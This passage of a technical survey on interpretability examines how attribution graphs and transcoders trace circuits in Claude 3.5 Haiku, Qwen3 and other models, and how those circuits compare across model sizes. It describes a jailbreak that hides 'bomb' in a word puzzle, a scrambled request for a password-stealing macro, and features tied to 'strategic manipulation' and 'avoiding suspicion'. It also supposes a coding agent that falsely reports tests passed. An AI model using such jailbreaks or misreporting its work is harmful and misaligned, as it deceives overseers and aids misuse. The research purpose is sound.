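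Better checks after training may be easier to achieve. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that seem to stand for green and are both active when a prompt asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. Their usual connections to later features explained the difference, as the second connects mainly to features for colour codes. The researchers therefore suppressed the second feature on a question about the code for green, and the answer changed from green's code to blue's.

 

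This kind of prediction, made before the experiment, is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards, but it is not yet reliable. In ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, a language model had to guess which feature would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.5, its average score was 0.457 when it saw only example texts and 0.381 when it also saw the later connections.

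## Recognising prompts on which the graph leaves out the computation

Some graphs never suggest a mechanism that an intervention could test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say the rate is hard to quantify precisely, and they don't report how many prompts they tried or what counted as satisfying. They also picked the prompts themselves, so the success rate on ordinary conversations could be quite different. It is probably lower, because many conversations are longer than anything they could graph.

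The published case studies are all successes. Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also list kinds of prompt on which their graphs usually fail, including prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, problems that take many internal steps, obscure or garbled text, and prompts whose answer repeats an earlier word. Graphs also do badly when a behaviour is spread over many output tokens, or when the question is why the model did *not* do something.

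### Attention patterns that the graph takes as given

A graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it can trace information from one position to another but can't show why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how it picked out that word rather than another.

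Research on much smaller models had already found an answer in *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. On this prompt, the attribution graph explains less than the older method did.

A multiple-choice question causes more trouble because the missing part is harder to guess. Haiku is asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributes its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and nothing in this path involves history. Ameisen and colleagues had to search further to find three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

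The sign that a graph has left out the computation is an edge that runs almost directly from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output. Such a graph can still get a good coverage score, because a short path through readable features contains few errors.

Sometimes the omission shows up only in an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) that hides the word "bomb" in a word puzzle. Haiku begins to give instructions, then breaks off after one sentence with "However, I cannot". In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promote the word "However". When the researchers set these features to zero and kept attention frozen, Haiku mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change, Haiku carried on with the instructions. The new-sentence features evidently helped make the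 refusal possible through an effect on attention that the graph couldn't show. Running an intervention both with and without frozen attention is an easy way to check for omissions of this kind.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a repair in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head compares a position that receives information (the *query* side) with a position the information might come from (the *key* side). The head computes a score for each possible key position, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

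Let x_q and x_k be the residual stream vectors at the two positions and W a matrix that is fixed for each head. If autoencoder features with activations aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ describe the two vectors, the score splits like this:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for errors and biases

Each term belongs to one pair of features. If a query-side feature has an activation of 2, a key-side feature has an activation of 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A researcher can sort the pairs by the size of their contributions and examine the largest. A precedent is *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which examines the features behind an important attention link in one example.

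In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the pairs in the relevant heads search for any name and, separately, for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads, which attend from first names back to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr", have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from only the key side of the relevant heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to change roughly 3–10% of the heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze attention in all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

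In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to whichever option has active "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The original graph left this out. But Kamath and colleagues could only partly trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other positions.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study why Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear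 evidence of this.

The drawback of this repair is the number of possible paths. An edge between two transcoder features can pass through a head, or skip attention, at every layer in between, so five layers with 16 heads each give 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, their edges through MLPs are approximations that may hold only for the prompt being studied, whereas transcoder edges add up exactly.

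A score also doesn't explain an attention weight by itself, because the weight depends on the scores of the other positions too. With scores of 3 and 1, two positions get weights of 88% and 12%. If the second score rises to 3, the first weight falls to 50% even though the first score is the same. The explanation for a weight may therefore lie in why the head didn't attend to another position, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

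### Wrong answers for users who state harmful intent

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Goel, Gurnee, Wang and Batson used feature pairs to explain a safety-related behaviour. Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, which is about chance level. A model that reliably chose the wrong option would have scored close to zero.

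The interference took place in attention. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that Haiku had not started to represent the wrong option as true. But the heads that select answers often didn't attend mainly to the right option. They should have if a late layer had switched the answer after attention had fetched the right one.

The feature pairs pointed to a single query-side feature, which is normally active when an assistant notices harm in a request and offers an alternative. In a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with features for harmful phrases was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. This lowers attention to harmful content, presumably most of all to the correct option, because it contains the information a harmful user would need. The feature hardly interacted with the "correct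 answer" features, which had seemed the obvious candidates.

Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. The second result is better evidence that the feature caused the errors by disturbing attention, because the narrower intervention leaves the feature's other effects in place. An ordinary attribution graph would have held the disturbed attention fixed and traced the output back to the wrong letter.

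A test on the key side gave less clear results. If harm features divert attention from the right option, suppressing them there should raise accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening them on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. The error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The base model, before Haiku was trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements, but it is unclear whether the later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. Anthropic asks readers to treat such results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

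### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

A more ambitious approach is to replace the attention layers with sparse units too. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention* that their first attempt, a layer of many simple heads, produced some readable heads but ran into training problems they couldn't solve. Their smaller experiments on an 18-layer model suggest that the original heads make poor units because attention features are spread over several heads and even several layers. When they tied each learned attention feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. An autoencoder trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

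Jermyn and colleagues had more success with *multi-token transcoders*, which learn features together with the mixture of heads that moves them. The features are often easy to interpret, but the transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns and so can't explain those patterns.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, propose Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers meant to separate behaviours that the original heads share. Combined with transcoders on a two-layer model, Lorsa recovered the induction circuit, but the model was too weak to show much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa and transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that anyone can draw attribution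 graphs that use both online. For each attention unit, Neuronpedia lists the feature pairs that account for where it attends.

One can also change the underlying model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two models with a penalty on attention connections, while keeping the prediction loss within a few hundredths of the original. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its possible connections, and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. On ten GPT-2 graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge required 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model, and computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours.

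Draye and colleagues didn't draw attribution graphs for OLMo-7B because training a CLT for it would have taken too much compute. Using a different method, they found that circuits in the retrained OLMo were smaller. All these results describe the retrained models, which predict text about as well as the originals but may do it differently. A circuit found in a retrained model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original.

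### Computations hidden in error nodes

Repairing attention doesn't help if the transcoder lacks the necessary features. Ameisen and colleagues sent Haiku a request for an office macro that steals passwords, with the letters scrambled and oddly capitalised, and Haiku refused. The graph shows refusal features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request.

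A transcoder learns features from its training text, which contains few such strings. Rare names cause the same problem, and leaving out a whole type of text can too. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in replacement models they had trained only on pretraining text, without conversations between users and an assistant. A graph drawn from one of these models would probably miss the main cause of a refusal, however many features the transcoder had.

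This failure is the easiest to see if one checks each token position separately. Suppose 30% of the influence on an output comes from errors. An overall score is the same whether the errors are spread evenly or all occur at the one token that decides the answer, though the first may be tolerable and the second is not.

When a feature is missing from the graph, a reader can also wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the corresponding mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, we can't tell from the graphs whether Haiku didn't plan ahead or the CLT didn't learn features for the planned words.

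### Features that matter because they are off

Attribution graphs normally contain only active features, but a model's behaviour can depend on a feature being switched off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0.5 and receives an input of 0.9 because a user has asked a question. If a "familiar name" feature then contributes −0.6, the total is 0.3 and the "can't answer" feature stays off. The graph leaves out both this feature and the −0.6 contribution, although that contribution is why the model answers.

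Haiku has a similar circuit. In conversations, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher has to find out what suppressed these features.

Ameisen and colleagues found the circuit by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features active on at least one of them. They could then add the inactive features to the graph by hand. This works only if the researcher suspects in advance which contrast matters. It also left some behaviour unexplained. Based on the graph, Lindsey and colleagues expected that activating an "unknown names" feature would produce a refusal, but it didn't.

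In the jailbreak example, Haiku wrote "BOMB" as its first word but didn't refuse until a sentence later. The graph for the next word contains features for bombs and for giving instructions, but nothing that explains the delay. Lindsey and colleagues looked for refusal-related features and found two, active at about 30% and 10% of the highest levels they reach on a direct request. They suspected that Haiku had represented "bomb" and "how to make one" but hadn't yet combined them. When they switched on a "make a bomb" feature at ten times its later strength, Haiku could refuse at once, but only if they let attention change.

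Readers can recognise this failure from the question they are asking, but not from the graph itself. A standard graph is the wrong tool for explaining why a model didn't do something. Ameisen and colleagues suggest an automatic search that would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on. The fixed weights between features also cover inactive features, but many of these weights are meaningless interference. An obvious filter is to keep only pairs of features that tend to occur together, but this would discard pairs in which one feature prevents the other from activating.

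### Concepts split over many features

A feature can be active and readable but too narrow, a problem called *feature splitting*. For example, none of the "say during" features in Haiku's CLT was active on all twelve test prompts. In the related problem of *feature absorption*, specific features activate in place of a general feature in some cases, which might leave a feature for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

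Within one graph, the sign is a cluster of nodes with nearly the same label and similar edges. Across several graphs, the sign is that the same behaviour involves different features each time. Labels can also include irrelevant details. In Haiku's graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, but the law part has little to do with the answer.

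Feature splitting makes it hard to tell how general a mechanism is. A researcher who finds different features on a second prompt may still be looking at the same mechanism, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the generality they observe as a lower bound. Pruning could also remove a split concept from the graph, because ten features that share the concept's influence might each fall below the cutoff.

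Grouping features into supernodes helps, but doing it by hand is slow and subjective. *ADAG* (2026) automates this by clustering units according to what influences them and what they contribute to. It sorts the units behind a set of state-capital questions into 64 groups, each with a description. Other researchers train autoencoders to learn broad and narrow features at the same time.

### Larger models, longer prompts and written reasoning

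There is little direct evidence on how these failures change with scale, and the best of it concerns missing features. Haiku's CLT failed to reproduce nearly twice as much of the MLP output as the CLT for the 18-layer model, although the two differed in more than size. Lindsey and colleagues also report that errors are a particular problem on prompts that require many steps, which makes sense if each extra step is another chance to encounter an error. Length alone may be less of a problem, since Der and colleagues found that coverage scores rose as conversations grew longer, at least for their turn-averaged autoencoders.

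The evidence links feature splitting to transcoder size, since the "say during" features became narrower as Haiku's CLT grew. Larger models have more concepts to cover and so need larger transcoders, which should make splitting worse, but nobody has separated the effect of model size from that of transcoder size. There is no obvious reason why a longer prompt would split features further, though it gives researchers more features to group.

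The case for attention is mostly conjecture. A larger model can spread a computation over more heads, and a longer prompt gives each head more positions to attend to. Even in GPT-2, one connection in the graph for 'The opposite of "large" is' involved more than forty heads, compared with five after Draye and colleagues retrained the model. Kamath and colleagues' examples are all short, so they don't show whether lists of feature pairs stay readable when the relevant fact is thousands of tokens away.

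Suppressed features should be harder to find in larger transcoders because there are more candidates. In Haiku's CLT, more than 99.999% of features are inactive on a typical token. Longer prompts probably also make suppressed features harder to find, because it is difficult to write two long texts that differ only in the relevant respect.

Long written reasoning is also hard to study because each graph explains only one output token. Reading a graph for every token of a thousand-token answer would take too long, and it is often unclear which tokens matter. For the jailbreak, Lindsey and colleagues drew separate graphs for "make", "a" and "bomb". They found mostly grammar and copying, and none of the graphs showed why Haiku hadn't refused.

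Written reasoning might also make each graph simpler, because a model that writes down an intermediate result has less to compute before the next token. Much of the explanation would then depend on which earlier results the model attends to, which a graph with frozen attention can't show. Researchers could test both ideas by having a model answer the same questions with and without written steps, then comparing the path lengths, the error shares and the number of edges that only copy information.

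## Reading circuits in larger models and comparing them with smaller ones

When an attribution graph explains a model's response to a prompt, it can help answer a question about the model that the output alone leaves open. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls a fact in two steps and how it writes a rhyming line. Other researchers have since looked for similar mechanisms in smaller, open models, which makes it possible to ask how circuits change with model size.

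### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could give the same answer from a link between Dallas and Austin that it memorised from similar sentences in its training text.

The graph contains both. There is a shortcut that bypasses Texas, and there is also a two-step route:

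```
"Dallas"   →  Texas features            →  "say Austin"  →  Austin
"capital"  →  "say a capital" features  →  "say Austin"
```

To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Reversing the "Dallas" group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Reversing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they reversed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with a word that wasn't a capital.

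Another experiment changed the state in the middle step. The researchers drew a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link can't explain this, because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The same method worked for other places, although the features for those that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. The experiment shows that Haiku can use the state to find the capital, but not how much the original answer depended on this two-step route rather than the shortcut.

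The two-step route also appears outside production models. Birardi and Paulo made similar swaps in Gemma 2 2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states. The answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence in the graph. However, they counted a pair as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, so 72.8% isn't the success rate for the state step alone. Swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked. Birardi and Paulo think this is because Gemma seldom ranks those capitals first even without intervention, which would be a gap in its knowledge rather than a different mechanism.

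### Planning a rhyme

For the second task, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one word at a time could improvise, as the researchers expected, by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. It could also choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it.

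The attribution graph linked "rabbit" to features active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The researchers then tried to change the plan by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also drew a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line, and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" made Haiku write a transition that suited "habit" instead. So the planned word affected the words leading up to it as well as the ending.

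In a broader test, "rabbit" or "green" was injected into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme. This shows that Haiku can write towards an injected word. The evidence that it also writes towards a planned word without an injection comes from the original graphs, which contained planned words in only about half the poems.

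### Attribution graphs in system cards

Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model when the study came out. The company later tried attribution graphs on a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with that model, lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods that the team "experimented with" as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The others were sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

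The team used the graphs in the alignment assessment to investigate specific behaviours. To explain how Anthropic chose the safety level for the release, the card lists automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, expert attempts to misuse it, and outside assessments, but not the graphs. On the risk from automated AI research, the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of employees. So the graphs helped people understand behaviours they had already noticed, but there is no sign that a release decision depended on the graphs.

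According to an outside summary called *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used a simpler method for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The team trained an autoencoder on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered for a behaviour. Some of these features represented concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Covering one layer takes much less compute than covering a whole model. This method can show that a concept influenced an action, but not the chain of steps from the prompt to the action.

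None of this shows how circuits differ between a small model and a large one. The evidence on that comes mostly from open models, and partly from the two models Anthropic studied in 2025.

### Addition and translation at two sizes

Addition is the simplest case to compare because both of Anthropic's models can do it. Ameisen and colleagues found families of features in the 18-layer model similar to those Haiku uses for 36 + 59. The smaller model's features are less precise, and it gets 98.6% of sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku. The features may be less precise partly because the smaller model's transcoder has a third as many of them and may merge some that the larger one keeps separate. But a transcoder can't cause the underlying model's wrong answers, so at least part of the difference is between the models themselves.

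Simple sums may be too easy a test to show what a larger model gains. In Haiku, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. One reference is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Two models could both add perfectly and still differ in how many situations make them use the addition circuit. Checking whether the 18-layer model reuses its circuit in the same way would be more informative than comparing accuracy.

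Lindsey and colleagues did make one comparison of this kind, looking at how many features different languages share. They took paragraphs on many topics, had them translated into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. This suggests that the larger model relies more on concepts that don't depend on language. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, which matters because two transcoders with different numbers of active features would show different amounts of overlap by chance.

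### Two conditions for calling something a plan

Two models are too few to show a trend, and Anthropic's two also differ in much more than size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in five models from the Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the same kind of per-layer transcoder for each.

They began by tightening the definition. Earlier studies had often trained a small classifier to predict a model's future words from its internal activity, and treated success as evidence of planning. But a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict several steps ahead without planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

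- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later on, and not as the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce a context that the word fits into.

When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from outputting "Austin" later. This would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the model would output "is" whatever the capital was.

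A better test needs a small word that depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. They also used 360 subtraction sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer determines whether "is" or "are" comes next. All the models did well on the common forms, "a" and "are", so the table shows the rarer ones:

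| | 0.6B and 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "an" when it should | never | sometimes | more often | over 80% of the time |
| Writes "is" when it should | fails | just below chance | always | always |
| Has features for the planned word on "an" prompts | seldom | mostly when it succeeds | mostly when it succeeds | whether or not it succeeds |

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting activate a "say an" feature. To test such links across the dataset, the researchers set the planned-word features to zero where a model had been right and multiplied them by five where it had been wrong. On the "an" sentences, zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them raised it sharply. Multiplying random features didn't help. The interventions also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which seem to have the mechanism,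 although the features that drive it often don't activate.

The "accountant" feature seems to raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features, not directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained, the effects became much weaker. The same pattern appeared for "is 1", which is harder to dismiss as one long word than "an accountant" is. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", worked badly. Even the larger models had few features for the planned word, and changing them had little effect.

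Rhyming showed much less planning. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. Replacing the features for that sound with those for another made the 8B and 14B models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under this intervention. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to the new rhyme, the new line should have made that rhyme easier to complete, but it made almost no difference.

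Together with Haiku's "rabbit", this result doesn't quite show that planning a whole line ahead takes a larger model. Haiku represented a specific word, and a line can lead up to a rabbit, but it can't easily lead up to a sound that dozens of words share. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the second condition is hard to measure here. They also found a few features for specific words, such as "night" just before "in the night". Steering with these features made larger models adapt the surrounding phrase more often than smaller ones, which fits the idea that planning grows with size, but the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

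### Agent memory from 0.6B to 14B

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory*, applied circuit tracing to a more practical task. An assistant that remembers its users needs software to store facts between conversations. With mem0, an open-source system of this kind, the language model does three separate jobs:

- **Write:** extract facts about the user from a conversation.
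- **Manage:** compare a new fact with a stored one and choose to add, update, delete or do nothing.
- **Read:** answer a question using the facts that the software has retrieved.

Mistakes are easy to miss because each output looks normal. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8B model kept the fact.

For each job and each model, the researchers drew 200 graphs on prompts the model had handled correctly. They used 70% of the graphs to find the ten features that recurred most often. On the prompts for the remaining graphs, they set those ten features to zero and measured how much the probability of the model's answer token changed. They then subtracted the change caused by zeroing random active features in the same layers. The size of the difference is the *causal gap*. A gap of 0.7 means the ten features changed the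 probability by about 70 percentage points more than random ones did.

| | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

At the smallest size in both families, only Manage has a clear gap. At 4B, all three jobs have a clear gap, and Write and Read begin to share a cluster of features in the last few layers. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them.

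The gaps in the table are not a reliable measure of ability, as the 14B row shows. The 14B model's gap for Manage is less than a fifth of the smallest model's, but it is unlikely to be worse at managing memories. Larger models probably spread the work over more features, so removing ten leaves most of it intact. Mao and colleagues checked this for Write by removing up to 100 features. The gap hardly changed at 4B, rose from 0.224 to 0.358 at 8B, and rose from 0.351 to about 0.41 at 14B.

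The same explanation might apply to the zeros at 0.6B. That model recalled 54% of the facts in the full memory system, and all of its graphs came from prompts it answered correctly, so it was extracting facts somehow. Its recurring Write features were scattered over ten layers, and Mao and colleagues report the test with up to 100 features only for the three larger models. The model could also be copying facts mainly through attention, which the method freezes. Mao and colleagues define "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution through the MLPs, which is a narrower claim than the absence of a circuit.

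The order also depends on how the software prompts the model. A-MEM, another memory system, has the model write keywords and tags instead of full sentences, and with A-MEM even the 0.6B model shows a sizeable gap for Write. Mao and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about the order to mem0.

A causal gap may also be a poor guide to performance on a whole task. When the researchers zeroed a larger set of Write and Read features in the running system, fact recall fell from 90% to 24% at 8B, but only from 84% to 79% at 4B, which has the largest gap in the table. The gap measures the effect on one token at a fixed point in the output, and a model may still express the fact in other words.

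### Are the replacements comparable?

The memory study used transcoders with fewer active features per token for the 0.6B and 14B models, and standard ones for the 4B and 8B models. A worse transcoder at 0.6B could explain the circuits missing from that model, so Mao and colleagues measured top-token agreement. It was 98.7% at 0.6B and 14B and 97.3% at 4B and 8B, a difference of two prompts out of the 150 used per model. They conclude that transcoder quality can't explain the missing circuits.

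The check is useful, but it rules out less than that. These figures are far above the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues' best CLT reached on its harder test, and the two sets of output probabilities were also extremely close. One possible reason is that the memory prompts end in the middle of a fixed format, where the next token may be easy to predict. Another is that the replacement models included their error terms. Mao and colleagues don't specify which it was in their description of the check. Completeness scores for each job would be more informative.

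The replication on Gemma 3 is stronger evidence because the order was the same with transcoders that another group had trained in a different way. A flaw in one set of transcoders would be unlikely to produce this agreement.

### What else can distort a comparison

Both Qwen3 studies used 163,840 features per layer at every model size. That is 160 features per residual stream dimension for the 0.6B model but only 32 for the 14B model, so the larger model's transcoder probably misses more of its concepts. This strengthens the result on the "an" task, because Hanna and Ameisen found more planning features in the larger models despite having fewer transcoder features per dimension. It also makes negative results harder to interpret. For instance, they found more features for the number 1 than for higher numbers, but couldn't tell whether the others were missing from the models or only from the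 transcoders.

Zeroing ten active features does more damage in a sparser transcoder, because fewer features are active per token and any ten of them make up a larger share of the computation. This should have made the gaps at 0.6B and 14B look larger than they would with the standard variant.

Manual choices can create differences between graphs even within a single model, as with the human and automatic groupings of the Dallas graph. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the pruned graphs would therefore underestimate how much the three computations share, and the same could easily happen when comparing two models.

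A small model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the mechanism under study. Before concluding that small Qwen3 models don't plan, Hanna and Ameisen checked that they could do the subtraction. Models of every size produced the right number when given the correct verb, and the small ones did so even when given the wrong verb, writing things like "there are 1 dog". The small models could therefore do the arithmetic but lacked the link from the number back to the verb.

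Some tasks can't be used to compare circuits across model sizes because the models struggle too much with them. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to study cases where a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer, but models up to 14B parameters struggled too much with the task. Restricting the study to correct answers, as Mao and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem but creates another, because the examples a weak model gets right are likely to be the easier ones.

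### A procedure for a fair comparison

These problems are manageable if researchers plan for them before they draw any graphs. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Use at least three sizes from one model family.** The models then share most of their training data and design. A second family can follow as a replication.
2. **Test the behaviour and its parts.** Give each model the intermediate answer and see whether it can finish the task. Then run the comparison on both shared prompts and prompts matched for difficulty, as for coverage scores.
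3. **Train the transcoders with one recipe.** Use several feature counts per model and similar L0 values. Report top-token agreement without error terms, and report completeness, both on the prompts under study.
4. **Fix the rules for choosing features in advance.** Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it directly promoted the planned word, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. Where labels need judgement, the person labelling shouldn't know which model a feature comes from.
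5. **Remove more and more features until the effect levels off.** Compare the whole curves, with random features from the same layers as a control. A single cutoff such as ten features favours models that concentrate their work.
6. **Compare roles instead of individual features.** Feature numbers mean nothing across models, and layer 34 of 36 is a different place from layer 34 of 80. Two circuits match if suppressing the corresponding step has the same effect in both.
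7. **Include a circuit that both models should have.** If the method can't find the two-step route from Dallas to Austin in a model that answers the question by that route, then its failure to find something subtler in the same model means very little.

The third step takes most of the compute. With ready-made transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen's experiments take about one day on a single H200 GPU, and the main results of the memory study took about 160 GPU-hours. Training several matched sets of transcoders for each model would take far more, which is probably why both studies used the one available set.

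## Choosing between a learned replacement and other methods on a large model

Most people with a question about a large model don't need several matched sets of transcoders, and some don't need any. Suppose a company runs an open model with 70 billion parameters as a coding agent, and the model reports that its tests passed when it never ran them. The company may want a warning before each false report, a way to prevent them, or an explanation of what leads to them. An attribution graph can help with the explanation. But the earlier estimate implies that training a CLT for this model, with as many features as Haiku's, would take around 550,000 GPU-hours, and the company can get a warning or a fix with far less compute.

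In return, a replacement provides a few hundred active units per token, many of them readable, and the connections between them. The model's own neurons also have connections, need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Several studies from 2026 dispute the usual objection that people can't read these neurons.

### Tracing a circuit through neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with autoencoders underrated neurons, partly because they used the MLP's outputs instead of its neuron values. Each MLP in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron values and then mixes them into an output of 4,096 numbers. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages neurons to line up with useful distinctions during training, while nothing similar acts on the individual output numbers.

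To find the neurons behind an answer, Arora and colleagues use an attribution method called RelP:

1. They run the model on a prompt and record every neuron's value.
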